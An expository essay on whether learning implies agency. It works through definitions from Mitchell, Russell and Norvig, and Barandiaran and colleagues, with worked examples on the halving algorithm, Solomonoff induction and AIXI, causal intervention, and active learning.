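# Learning systems and agents: how the two definitions relate

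## What counts as a learner and what counts as an agent

A learning system, or learner, is one whose performance on some task improves with experience. An agent is a system that acts on an environment, on most definitions in pursuit of a goal. Many familiar things are both, such as a dog that works out how to open a gate or a program that gets better at chess by playing it. People don't separate the two ideas in everyday speech, since someone who learns from mistakes was normally trying to do something. But whether a system learns depends on how its performance changes over time, while agency depends on how its outputs affect its surroundings and, for most writers, on a goal. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "agent" in different senses.

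### Learning

The standard definition of learning in computer science comes from Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997): a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if E improves its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P. Experience is whatever the system takes in that raises its score. Course slides from Seoul National University apply these terms to some of Mitchell's examples. A checkers program's task is to play checkers, its performance measure is the percentage of games it wins, and its experience is practice against itself. A handwriting program's task is to sort images of words, its measure is the percentage it gets right, and its experience is a database of words labelled with the correct readings.

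Mitchell's definition covers both the checkers program, which generates its own experience by playing, and the handwriting program, which works through a finished database. The handwriting program is a passive learner because its outputs don't affect which word comes next.

Success in learning means success on new cases. *Learning Issues*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes two predictors that have seen the same list of yes-or-no examples. One answers "yes" to everything except the negative examples on the list, and the other answers "no" to everything except the positive ones. Both are perfect on the list, but they disagree about every case outside it. Somebody other than the learner may choose the measure of success. Mitchell's definition doesn't require the program to represent its performance measure, P, let alone pursue it.

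Not all learning involves mistakes, either. Feedback is information about how good an output was, used to change later outputs. Lecture notes from San José State University classify learning by how much feedback the system gets. In supervised learning, the system sees inputs paired with the right outputs. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards or punishments, as when an automated taxi gets no tip after a rough ride. In unsupervised learning, it finds patterns, such as clusters of similar examples, without explicit feedback.

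### Agency, from thin definitions to thick ones

The least demanding definition of an agent in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". The environment is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and that its outputs may affect. A person's sensors are eyes and ears, and a program's may be keystrokes and network packets. The definition requires neither a goal nor learning. Russell and Norvig offer it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A pocket calculator fits the definition, since it can be described as choosing to display 4 when it receives "2 + 2 =", but they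 add that this description hardly helps anyone understand calculators.

The mathematical version requires even less. An agent is any function from histories to actions, where a history is the full sequence of inputs so far. In reinforcement learning, such a function is usually called a policy. Russell and Norvig illustrate it with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. At each step the cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible inputs. It can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Over three steps there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible histories, and any table that assigns an action to each of them is a policy. One table assigns sucking when the current square is dirty and moving to the other square when it is clean. Another assigns moving left to every history. Neither table records whether a designer typed in its entries, a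 learning algorithm found them, or someone drew them at random.

Russell and Norvig use a performance measure to tell good tables from bad ones. It scores the sequence of environment states that results from the agent's actions. After each history, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. Mitchell's definition of learning also contains a performance measure, which may be one reason the two notions look so alike. But learning concerns how a system's scores change with experience, while rationality concerns how good each choice is on the evidence available at the time. A system can therefore choose as well as possible from its first step without ever improving, and years of improvement can still leave a system bad at its task.

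Most other definitions make pursuing a goal part of what it means to be an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions from computer science. Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires an agent to act autonomously to meet its design objectives. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition is more demanding, since the agent must act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". None of the seven requires improvement with experience. The closest is a 2023 description of simulated characters that remember past days and reflect on them while planning the next, but it describes one family of programs more than it provides a general test. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) summarizes the goal-based view as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster also expects an agentic system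 to persist over time, decide for itself when to act, and work in an environment that nobody has fully described in advance.

A much thicker account comes from the philosophy of biology and cognitive science. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object that definitions like Russell and Norvig's lean on words such as "perceiving" and "acting" without explaining them. Their own account has three conditions:

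- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. A line that an observer finds convenient is not enough, because the observer would then need a further observer to mark *it* off, and so on.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
- **Normativity.** The system must regulate this activity by a norm that it can meet or fail to meet, and the norm must come from its own organisation (or, like a social norm, have become part of it). For a living thing the basic norm is to keep itself going.

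Asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down. Spending energy will not do as a criterion, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. The path of the movement will not do either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation. With s for the state of the system and e for the state of the environment, their scheme is:

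ds/dt = F_Q(s, e)

de/dt = G_Q(s, e)

Δp = H_T(s), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions Q. The third is asymmetrical because the system itself alters some of those conditions, p, during some interval T. For example, the diver's leg muscles end the contact with the rock, and from then on gravity acts on the diver exactly as it acts on the person who slipped.

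Their test cases show how much the conditions exclude. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the asymmetry condition because the mother drives the interaction. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's own body but fail the normativity condition because they follow no norm of the patient's. A swimming bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

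Many computer scientists will know this account in the four-part form given in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which splits normativity in two. In this version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in light of that goal. These conditions are looser than the original ones in a way that affects which systems count as agents. Abel and colleagues illustrate them with a thermostat, whose goal somebody else chose. Such a goal does not count under the original conditions, which require the norm to be the system's own. Researchers still disagree on this point. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which seeks a general theory of agency, warns that the concept stops distinguishing anything if it applies wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state.

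"Adaptation" in the four-part version is easily mistaken for learning. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output responds to its input, and that is enough for adaptation in this sense. The rule connecting the two stays the same for the life of the device. Ten winters of experience leave it no better at its job than it was on the first day, and by Mitchell's definition it has learned nothing. (Abel and colleagues argue that even this verdict depends on which changes one decides to count.)

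### Agents that learn

Russell and Norvig treat the learning agent as a separate design with four parts. The performance element takes in percepts and selects actions. In an automated taxi, it is everything the taxi uses to decide how to drive. The critic compares the results with a fixed standard of performance. The agent needs a critic because percepts don't include a judgment of whether a result is good. A chess program can receive the information that it has checkmated its opponent and still need a standard that counts checkmate as good. The learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element. If the taxi cuts across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the learning element may add a rule against doing that. The problem generator proposes actions that look worse in the short run but yield information, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces.

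Russell and Norvig remark that the performance element is what they had previously treated as the entire agent. Their earlier designs, which range from fixed condition-action rules to maximising expected utility, therefore work as agents without a learning element. They do think that a rational agent should learn what it can, except in the extreme case where its environment is completely known beforehand. But this is a claim about acting well and is not part of their definition of an agent.

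Reinforcement learning has a simpler picture, a loop. At each step the system receives an observation, its policy selects an action, the environment changes, and the system receives a number called the reward along with the next observation. The aim, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In this loop the system acts on the environment and uses rewards to change its policy, but it can do either without the other. If an engineer switches off the policy updates, the system keeps acting but stops learning. A program given a recording of somebody else's observations, actions and rewards may learn a great deal without acting on that environment at all.

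An action in the loop is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only registers the value that a variable happens to take. For example, someone who reads 15 degrees on a wall thermometer learns that the room is cold. If they then warm the bulb with a thumb until it reads 25, the room stays as cold as before. The reading is evidence about the room only while the room's temperature causes it, and now the thumb is causing it instead. In the notation of causal inference, P(room warm | reading = 25) is high, while P(room warm | do(reading = 25)) is the probability that the room was warm anyway. A passive learner does not intervene on the source of its data, although the data may include records of interventions by others.

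### Four cases

If learning and agency are separate properties, there should be systems with either one alone. Four simple cases fill the possible combinations.

| | Acts in pursuit of a goal | Does not act in pursuit of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns** | A robot that learns a maze | A spam filter that learns from corrections |
| **Does not learn** | A fixed thermostat | A rock |

The spam filter meets Mitchell's definition of learning. Its task is to sort mail, its measure is the share of messages it sorts correctly, and its experience is the user's corrections. It doesn't count as an agent because it selects a label based on the message's features, not on what will happen after the label is applied. The robot gets faster at reaching the maze's exit with practice, and it moves in order to reach the exit. The thermostat keeps the room near a set temperature using a rule that never changes.

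These placements assume a moderately demanding definition of agency, on which an agent acts on its environment in pursuit of a goal, no matter who set the goal. Less demanding and more demanding definitions change the table. Russell and Norvig's list of agent types includes a system for analysing satellite images whose only action is to display a category, and by that standard the spam filter is an agent too. In the purely mathematical sense, even the rock is an agent, with a policy of doing nothing after every history. The right-hand column is then empty, and learning implies agency only because everything is an agent. Under the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, the left-hand column is empty instead. The thermostat's goal is not its own, and they observe that people usually call robots agents only because a mechanical structure holds the parts together and an observer or designer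 finds the performance useful. The thermostat is the most disputed entry. Foster distinguishes executing a policy from generating one, and a thermostat only executes one. A causal definition requires an agent to be ready to act differently if its actions had different effects, which casts further doubt on whether the thermostat is an agent.

### The training process and its product

Even with a definition of agency settled, it can be unclear which system a claim is about. In *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning*, Domingos distinguishes the learner from the classifier. The learner takes a training set of inputs with their correct outputs and produces a classifier. The classifier takes a description of one item and outputs a class; his example is a spam filter. So "a spam filter that learns from corrections" is a filter together with a procedure that keeps revising it. A company can run the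 procedure on its own servers and send customers the finished filter, which stays the same until the next update. In that case, only the training process learns in Mitchell's sense.

The maze robot likewise joins the thermostat in the table once an engineer freezes its policy, because it still finds the exit but no longer improves with further runs. Large language models are a similar case, since a foundation model, as Foster notes, is a fixed function while it is in use. Russell and Norvig include the learning element in their learning agent, whereas Domingos separates the learner from what it produces, so whether the same machinery counts as learning can depend on which description is used.

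Goals are even easier to attribute to the wrong system than learning is. A training process that lowers a filter's error rate over thousands of steps looks like the pursuit of a goal, but this alone does not show that the filter pursues a low error rate. The process uses the error rate to adjust the filter, which may be no more than a rule about words and senders. Conversely, a process that only fits a program to records of expert chess games may produce a program that plays to win.

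The spam filter and the thermostat suggest that neither learning nor agency implies the other. But both devices are very simple, and one is a disputed case, so they do not settle the matter for systems that learn or act in more demanding ways. Must a system that learns from its mistakes act in pursuit of a goal? Must a system that pursues a goal have learned to do so, or keep learning? And do consistent preferences, a model of the world and a tendency to self-preservation follow from pursuing a goal alone, or only with further assumptions?

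## Learning from mistakes without acting on the world

One clear example is enough to show that a system can learn without acting in pursuit of a goal. The spam filter is not quite clear enough, because a user reads its labels and reacts to them. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning, has clearer examples because its models specify exactly what a learner receives and outputs.

### The mistake-bound model

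Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, treats learning as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an input, answers "yes" or "no", and finds out whether the answer was right. It may then change how it answers before the next trial. One fixed rule, the target, determines the right answer in every trial. There is no separate training period, so the learner has to answer from the first trial.

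Littlestone judges a learner by the total number of mistakes it makes. A mistake bound is an upper limit on this total that holds for every target rule in a given set and every sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses to cause as many mistakes as possible. The bound doesn't indicate when the mistakes will happen, since the adversary can repeat one easy input a million times before presenting a hard one.

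With only two possible answers, the feedback "wrong" reveals the right answer. If "yes" was wrong, "no" was right. The learner therefore loses nothing if somebody simply announces the right answer after each trial, and this version is better for testing whether a learner needs to influence anything. The message "wrong" depends on what the learner answered, whereas the announcement "the answer was yes" does not. (With ten possible answers the two kinds of feedback differ, because "wrong" then rules out only one of them, and what the learner finds out depends on its guess.)

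### Eight rules and at most three mistakes

Littlestone's simplest learner uses the halving algorithm. It starts with a list of all the rules that might be the target. For each input, it gives the answer that most rules on the list give, breaking ties either way. Once it is told the correct answer, it deletes every rule that gave the wrong one.

Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 8 and that the rules have the form "yes if the number is at least k", with k from 1 to 8. Let the target be k = 3, and let the learner answer "no" when there is a tie. One possible run looks like this:

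| Input | Rules giving "yes" | Rules giving "no" | Learner's answer | Right answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | k = 1 to 7 | k = 8 | yes | yes | k = 1 to 7 |
| 3 | k = 1 to 3 | k = 4 to 7 | no | yes | k = 1 to 3 |
| 2 | k = 1, 2 | k = 3 | yes | no | k = 3 |

After these three trials the learner makes no more mistakes. Its first mistake removed four of seven rules and its second removed two of three. The learner always gives the answer that at least half of the remaining rules give, and when that answer is wrong it deletes those rules, so each mistake removes at least half of the list. Eight rules therefore shrink to at most four after one mistake, two after the next, and one after a third. The target never leaves the list because it never gives a wrong answer. After three mistakes it is the only rule left, so a fourth mistake is impossible.

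After m mistakes, at most 8/2^m rules remain. At least one must remain, so 2^m ≤ 8 and m ≤ 3. The same reasoning gives a limit of log₂|C| mistakes for any finite set C of rules. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

The learner can make all three mistakes. If the target is k = 1 and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1, every vote is a tie, and the learner answers "no" and is wrong each time. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than three mistakes on these rules. An adversary can start with 4, continue with 2 or 6 and then with an odd number, and declare each answer wrong, and at every stage some rule still fits everything declared so far. The adversary can write down the whole list of inputs before the first trial, because anyone who knows a deterministic learner's program can work out its answers beforehand. So the learner need not have any influence over its inputs,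 even though the adversary seems to react to its answers.

Littlestone adds that the limit still holds if the learner deletes rules only after mistakes, and so learns nothing from the trials it gets right.

The proof assumes that the target is one of the rules on the list. Suppose instead that the right answer is "yes" only for even numbers, and that the inputs are 4, 3 and 5. The learner is wrong all three times, and the third mistake deletes the last rule on its list. If it treats an empty list as a tie and answers "no" from then on, it will be wrong about every even number it is given, so there is no limit on its mistakes.

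Listing every possible rule ensures that the right one is included, but it makes the guarantee useless. There are 2^8 = 256 ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to the numbers from 1 to 8, so the limit becomes log₂ 256 = 8 mistakes on eight numbers, which a learner could also achieve by memorising each answer as it came. Whatever the learner has seen so far, exactly half of the remaining rules give "yes" for any new number. *Learning Issues* states the general principle that a learner cannot predict unseen cases at all without a bias, a tendency to prefer some hypotheses to others. In the worked example, the learner's designer supplied the bias by choosing threshold rules.

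### From Solomonoff's predictor to Hutter's agent

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor with a far larger set of rules. Solomonoff induction takes in a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and predicts the next symbol. Its rules are all the computer programs that could be producing the sequence. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. A program ℓ bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ), which means that each extra bit halves its weight. The total weight behind a string x is

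ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

and the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

The halving argument still works with weights instead of rule counts. Suppose that the shortest program for the sequence is K bits long and that the predictor always picks the symbol with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight started at no more than 1, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. The shortest program always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so m can't exceed K. If a 100-bit program can generate the sequence, the predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. For eight rules with a weight of 1/8, or 2^(−3), each, this gives the earlier limit of three mistakes.

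Solomonoff also covered sequences that are partly random. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the sequence, then the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities, over all steps, is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This proof also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, although the hypotheses now include everything computable. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because ξ is not computable.

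In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes learning without acting on the world as passive. His examples include predicting how the planets move across the sky. In the late 1990s, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter (2003) writes that prediction "means guessing the future, but not influencing it", and he moves in stages from predicting the future to influencing it.

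The first stage assigns a loss to each output, but the outputs don't affect the world. For example, the loss from carrying or not carrying an umbrella depends on the weather, but the choice doesn't change the weather. The best strategy is then to minimise the expected loss at the current step. In the next stage, the probability of each input depends on the system's earlier outputs, as a chess opponent's reply depends on the move just made. An output can now have effects many steps later, so the system has to plan by comparing whole futures up to some horizon. Hutter then makes the loss (or, with the sign reversed, the reward) part of the input, so the system need not know in advance what will earn it. Finally, he replaces the true probabilities, which the system doesn't know, with Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs, where each program is now a candidate environment that responds to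 outputs.

With y for outputs, x for inputs, r for the reward contained in each input, and m for the horizon, AIXI's output at step k is

y_k = argmax over y_k of Σ_{x_k} max_{y_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{y_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(x_k … x_m | history, y_k … y_m)

Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum is a choice of output. The last factor, ξ, is Solomonoff's mixture with outputs added as conditions. AIXI learns through this factor, as experience rules out candidate environments, while the rewards and the maxima make it pursue a goal. Removing the rewards, the maxima and the dependence on y leaves a predictor that still learns. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes how AIXI reduces to the predictor if every candidate environment ignores the system's outputs.

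These additions change the consequences of a mistake. In an example that Legg takes from Hutter, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward and the other to no reward ever, and the agent cannot go back. A sequence predictor is never in this position, because its guesses don't affect which symbol comes next.

Another of Legg's examples has many buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, specifying the right one takes only 10 bits, but an agent has to try them one by one and presses about 500 wrong buttons on average before finding it. Suppose a halving learner is given the same 1,024 hypotheses and asked about each button in turn. Almost all the rules on its list give "no" for any particular button, so it keeps answering "no" and makes at most one mistake, when the rewarded button comes up. The learner makes fewer mistakes because it only has to classify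 the buttons it is shown and doesn't have to find the right one.

Acting also limits what the system finds out. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it doesn't. It may therefore be worth trying an action just to see what happens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats such exploration as a way to get more reward in the long run. A passive predictor gains nothing from exploring because it sees the same sequence whatever it predicts.

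### The argument, premise by premise

The halving learner provides the example needed to separate learning from agency. Suppose that somebody writes the whole list of inputs before the first trial and shreds each of the learner's answers unread. The argument then runs:

1. The halving learner learns.
2. Its answers change none of its inputs, nor anything else in its environment.
3. A system pursues a goal in an environment only if its outputs can make a difference to that environment.
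4. Therefore the halving learner does not pursue a goal in its environment, and learning does not imply agency in the sense that requires pursuing one.

Premise 1 follows from the proof of the mistake bound, given that the target is on the list. The learner also fits Mitchell's definition. Its task is to answer correctly, its performance measure is the number of mistakes, and its experience is the inputs and the announced answers.

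The example is designed so that premise 2 is true. A real computer would warm the room slightly, but neither the inputs nor the right answers depend on that. The premise includes the words "nor anything else" because a system can act on things it never observes, like someone who posts an anonymous letter and moves abroad. In the version that updates after every trial, the surviving rules depend only on the inputs and the right answers, so the learner would end up with the same rule even if its output were disconnected.

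Critics are most likely to reject premise 3, which is a claim about what agency means. The conclusion concerns only one learner. It leaves open whether most learners are agents and whether a system can learn some things only by acting.

### Is a prediction an action?

A critic might reply that answering is an action and that the learner's goal is to be right. Littlestone writes that "the goal of the learner is simply to make few mistakes". On this view, the learner needs no further effect on the world to act in pursuit of a goal.

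The goal belongs to the person who designed or chose the algorithm, which counts and deletes rules but doesn't count its mistakes. That doesn't settle whether the algorithm meets the definition in premise 3, because the definition doesn't exclude a thermostat for having a goal that comes from someone else.

A better response is that the two outputs have different effects. The thermostat's output changes the room's temperature, which is what its goal is about. If the learner answers "yes" to the number 5, this changes neither the number nor the right answer. Similarly, guessing that a face-down card is a queen doesn't change which card it is, even if the guess is right.

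The halving learner doesn't choose its answers for their effect on how many mistakes it makes, even though that number measures how well it does. So the critic would be wrong to insist that the match between answer and truth is itself the outcome the learner pursues. Suppose that answering "no" to the number 7 would turn every later input into an 8, for which all eight rules give "yes". The learner would then make at most one mistake by answering "no". An agent that knew this, wanted as few mistakes as possible and otherwise expected to make two or more would answer "no". The halving learner, with all eight rules still on its list, answers "yes" because seven of them give "yes". No step in its algorithm compares what would happen after each answer.

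The critic has a stronger case in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) use the thin mathematical definition of an agent, extended to cover policies that involve chance. They define an environment as any function that takes a history and an action and gives the probabilities of the next observation. Those probabilities need not depend on the action, so a passive predictor qualifies as an agent in an environment that its outputs don't affect.

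They work this out for continual supervised learning, in which a system labels a stream of objects whose mix may change over time. The action is the choice of a label. The next observation contains a new object, x_t, together with the right label for the previous one, y_t. The reward is

r(a_{t−1}, y_t) = +1 if a_{t−1} = y_t, and −1 otherwise

The halving learner fits this scheme. In the second row of the table, its input was 3 and its action was "no". It then observed the new input, 2, along with the correct label for the old one, "yes", and received a reward of −1. Abel and colleagues ask whether the best agents for such problems ever stop changing. If the threshold stays at 3, an agent can settle on that rule and still do as well as possible. If the threshold keeps moving, the best agents may all be ones that keep switching rules, in which case the problem is an example of what they call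 continual reinforcement learning.

So on the thin definition the predictor is an agent, and it even has a reward. If the reward counts as an input, premise 2 is no longer true, because the answer determines whether the learner receives +1 or −1. (Abel and colleagues leave open whether the reward comes from outside or from a function within the agent. In the second case premise 2 survives.)

But this influence is very slight. Legg classifies sequence prediction as a passive environment, meaning that the probability of each observation depends on earlier observations and not on actions. In one of his examples, the task is to predict the digits of π, and the reward for guessing a when the digit is o is 1 − |o − a|/9. Guessing 4 when the digit is 1 earns 2/3 instead of 1, but the following digits are the same either way. Hutter points out that for a predictor that knows the probabilities, maximising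 all future reward is the same as maximising the next reward, so it has no need to plan or explore. The formula still contains the parts that made Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, but they serve no purpose here.

An agent can have weaker guarantees than a plain predictor, even when its only task is prediction. For a simplified version of AIXI that looks only one step ahead, Hutter proves a limit on prediction mistakes proportional to 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. The plain predictor's limit is K. For a sequence with a 10-bit program, that means roughly a thousand mistakes for AIXI and ten for the predictor. AIXI's hypotheses include environments that respond to its outputs, and the proof guarantees only that each mistake eliminates at least one program, not half of them. Hutter suspects that the true limit is much closer to K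 but has no proof.

### What the thin definition costs

Researchers have good reasons for using the thin definition. It lets Abel and colleagues treat labelling a stream of pictures and finding a way through a maze as versions of the same problem. They say they see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. *Learning Issues* uses "agent" in the same broad way, applying it even to its two predictors that only fit their list of examples.

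Under this definition, calling a system an agent no longer supports the conclusions people usually draw from the word. It does not imply that the system's outputs change anything, or that the system would give a wrong answer now to avoid mistakes later. This is true even if the system receives rewards. A function that answers "no" to every input also collects rewards of +1 and −1, and it is as much an agent as AIXI is. By a theorem in the same paper, one can even describe it as searching among other policies. To conclude that a learner pursues goals, one would have to show that its outputs affect what happens later and that it selects them because of those effects.

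## What cannot be learned, or is hard to learn, without acting

The halving learner learns without acting, but it learns only a rule for labelling numbers. Causal relations seem harder to learn by watching. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the textbook definition of learning) argues that they cannot be learned that way. In *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), a passage from his book *Free Agents*, he writes that however regularly Y follows X, "the only way to really know that is a causal relation is to intervene", by preventing X and seeing whether Y still happens. He infers that artificial general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data.

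*The agent perspective* (Thomas, 2020) reports a milder view from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He believes that people build their model of the world by interacting with it, as a two-year-old learns physics by experimenting, and that machines will have to do the same to get closer to human intelligence.

Acting may be necessary for gaining causal knowledge, or it may only make that knowledge easier to gain. Even if someone has to act, it may not have to be the learner.

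### Two lamps

Suppose a panel has two lamps, X and Y. Every minute each lamp is either on (1) or off (0). Each is on half the time, and the two match 90 per cent of the time. Someone who watches long enough will find both lamps on in 45 per cent of minutes, both off in 45 per cent, only X on in 5 per cent and only Y on in 5 per cent.

At least three kinds of wiring produce exactly these frequencies. In the first, a random device sets X, and X drives Y, which takes the same value as X 90 per cent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. In the second, Y drives X in the same way. In the third, a hidden switch drives both, and X always matches the switch while Y matches it 90 per cent of the time.

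Now suppose that someone connects a lamp directly to a battery, which forces it on and cuts it off from whatever normally sets it.

| Wiring | Chance that Y is on when X is seen to be on | Chance that Y is on when X is forced on | Chance that X is on when Y is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y drives X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden switch drives both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

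P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 for all three wirings, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other two.

More watching doesn't help. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities, and these three give every sequence of lamps the same probability. Someone who begins by thinking them equally likely should still think so after a million minutes. By contrast, suppose that the person forces X on 20 times and Y comes on in 18 of them. Each time Y comes on, the odds that X drives Y, against either rival, rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each time it stays off, they fall by a factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The total is 1.8^18 × 0.2^2, or odds of nearly 1,600 to 1. (To tell the two rivals apart, the person would have to force Y.)

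A passive predictor does not need to know how the lamps are wired as long as nobody touches the panel. If it sees X on and predicts that Y is on, it will be right 90 per cent of the time under any wiring. It needs to know the wiring only if its task is to predict what happens when somebody forces a lamp on or off. Since the textbook definition ties learning to a task, the example shows a limit on learning only for tasks of that kind.

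### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the lamps are not a special case. The paper uses structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with given probabilities, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from the background variables and other observed variables. An intervention on an observed variable X replaces X's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

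Each model determines three layers of facts, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. Layer 1 contains the probabilities of observations. Layer 2 contains the probabilities of outcomes under each intervention. Layer 3 contains counterfactuals, such as the probability that a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the layers almost never collapse into each other, so facts from a lower layer leave some questions at a higher layer open. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The layers of seeing and doing never collapse, because for every model, some other model gives the same observations but different effects of interventions.

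The proof builds the other model. If the observed variables depend on one another, a rival in which a single hidden variable drives everything can reproduce all the observations, much like the hidden switch behind the lamps. If the variables don't depend on one another, one can add a dependence that never shows. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment, recovery and two hidden coin tosses. In the original model, one coin decides whether the patient gets the treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. The rival model works like this:

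| Coins | Gets the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so treatment looks unrelated to recovery. But in the rival model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. Only patients with coins 0 and 1 would benefit, and they never get the treatment unless somebody intervenes.

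The theorem limits experimenters too. Even complete knowledge of layer 2 almost always leaves some layer 3 questions unanswered, so some facts about causes can't be learned by either observing or acting.

### Assumptions and other people's experiments

The theorem applies to a learner that has only observations, but learners can also have assumptions, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Statisticians accept as normal that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in their review of the field, *Causal Inference*.

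In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hospital's records show that 74 per cent of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, and 40 per cent would if it gave it to nobody. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Only resistant people show a particular symptom, and physicians give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with the symptom and 10 per cent of those without it, so most of the people who take the drug are people it helps.

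Suppose that a researcher has the records and cannot run a trial. If she assumes that the symptom is the only thing that links the choice of treatment to a patient's chances, she can compare patients within each group. All the treated patients with the symptom survived, as did 1.6 per cent of the treated patients without it. The symptom occurs in 23.75 per cent of patients, which gives

P(survives | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

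This figure is correct, and she reached it without treating anyone. But she can't confirm her assumption from the records of treatment, symptom and survival. If the physicians had also based treatment on how pale a patient looked, and pallor was related to survival, the same calculation could have given a wrong answer.

The other way to learn this without acting is to use somebody else's interventions. If an engineer forced lamp X on 20 times and recorded what Y did, anyone who reads the record gets the same odds of nearly 1,600 to 1 as the engineer. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) treats the general version, in which a researcher combines datasets from different populations and experimental conditions. The intervention doesn't have to come from an agent. A short circuit that held X on for 20 minutes would work equally well, provided the reader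 had reason to think it was unrelated to Y or the hidden switch.

Mitchell is therefore right that regular succession alone doesn't establish a cause, but his argument doesn't show that the learner must be the one who intervenes.

### What a learner saves by choosing its questions

Even when a system can learn by watching alone, labelling the examples can take a lot of work. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled pictures. Labelling them took 48,940 people in 167 countries more than two years. Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by letting the learner choose which examples are labelled.

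The standard example is finding an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the threshold are labeled "yes" and numbers below it "no", and the learner has to locate the threshold to within one part in a thousand. If it receives labels for numbers drawn at random, it can only place the threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With n random numbers that gap is typically on the order of 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses which numbers are labeled can pick the midpoint of the gap each time. If the threshold is 0.3, it picks 0.5 and gets "yes", then 0.25 and gets "no", then 0.375 and gets "yes". Each label halves the gap, so ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024. As Zhu explains, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random numbers and on the order of log(1/ε) with chosen ones.

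The random learner could predict most of its labels from earlier ones, so asking for them wastes the labeller's time.

How much it helps to choose the questions depends on what there is to learn. If the line is divided into 1,000 short stretches and the label is "yes" on exactly one of them, the learner may need hundreds of questions however cleverly it chooses them, like the agent looking for the one rewarded button among 1,024.

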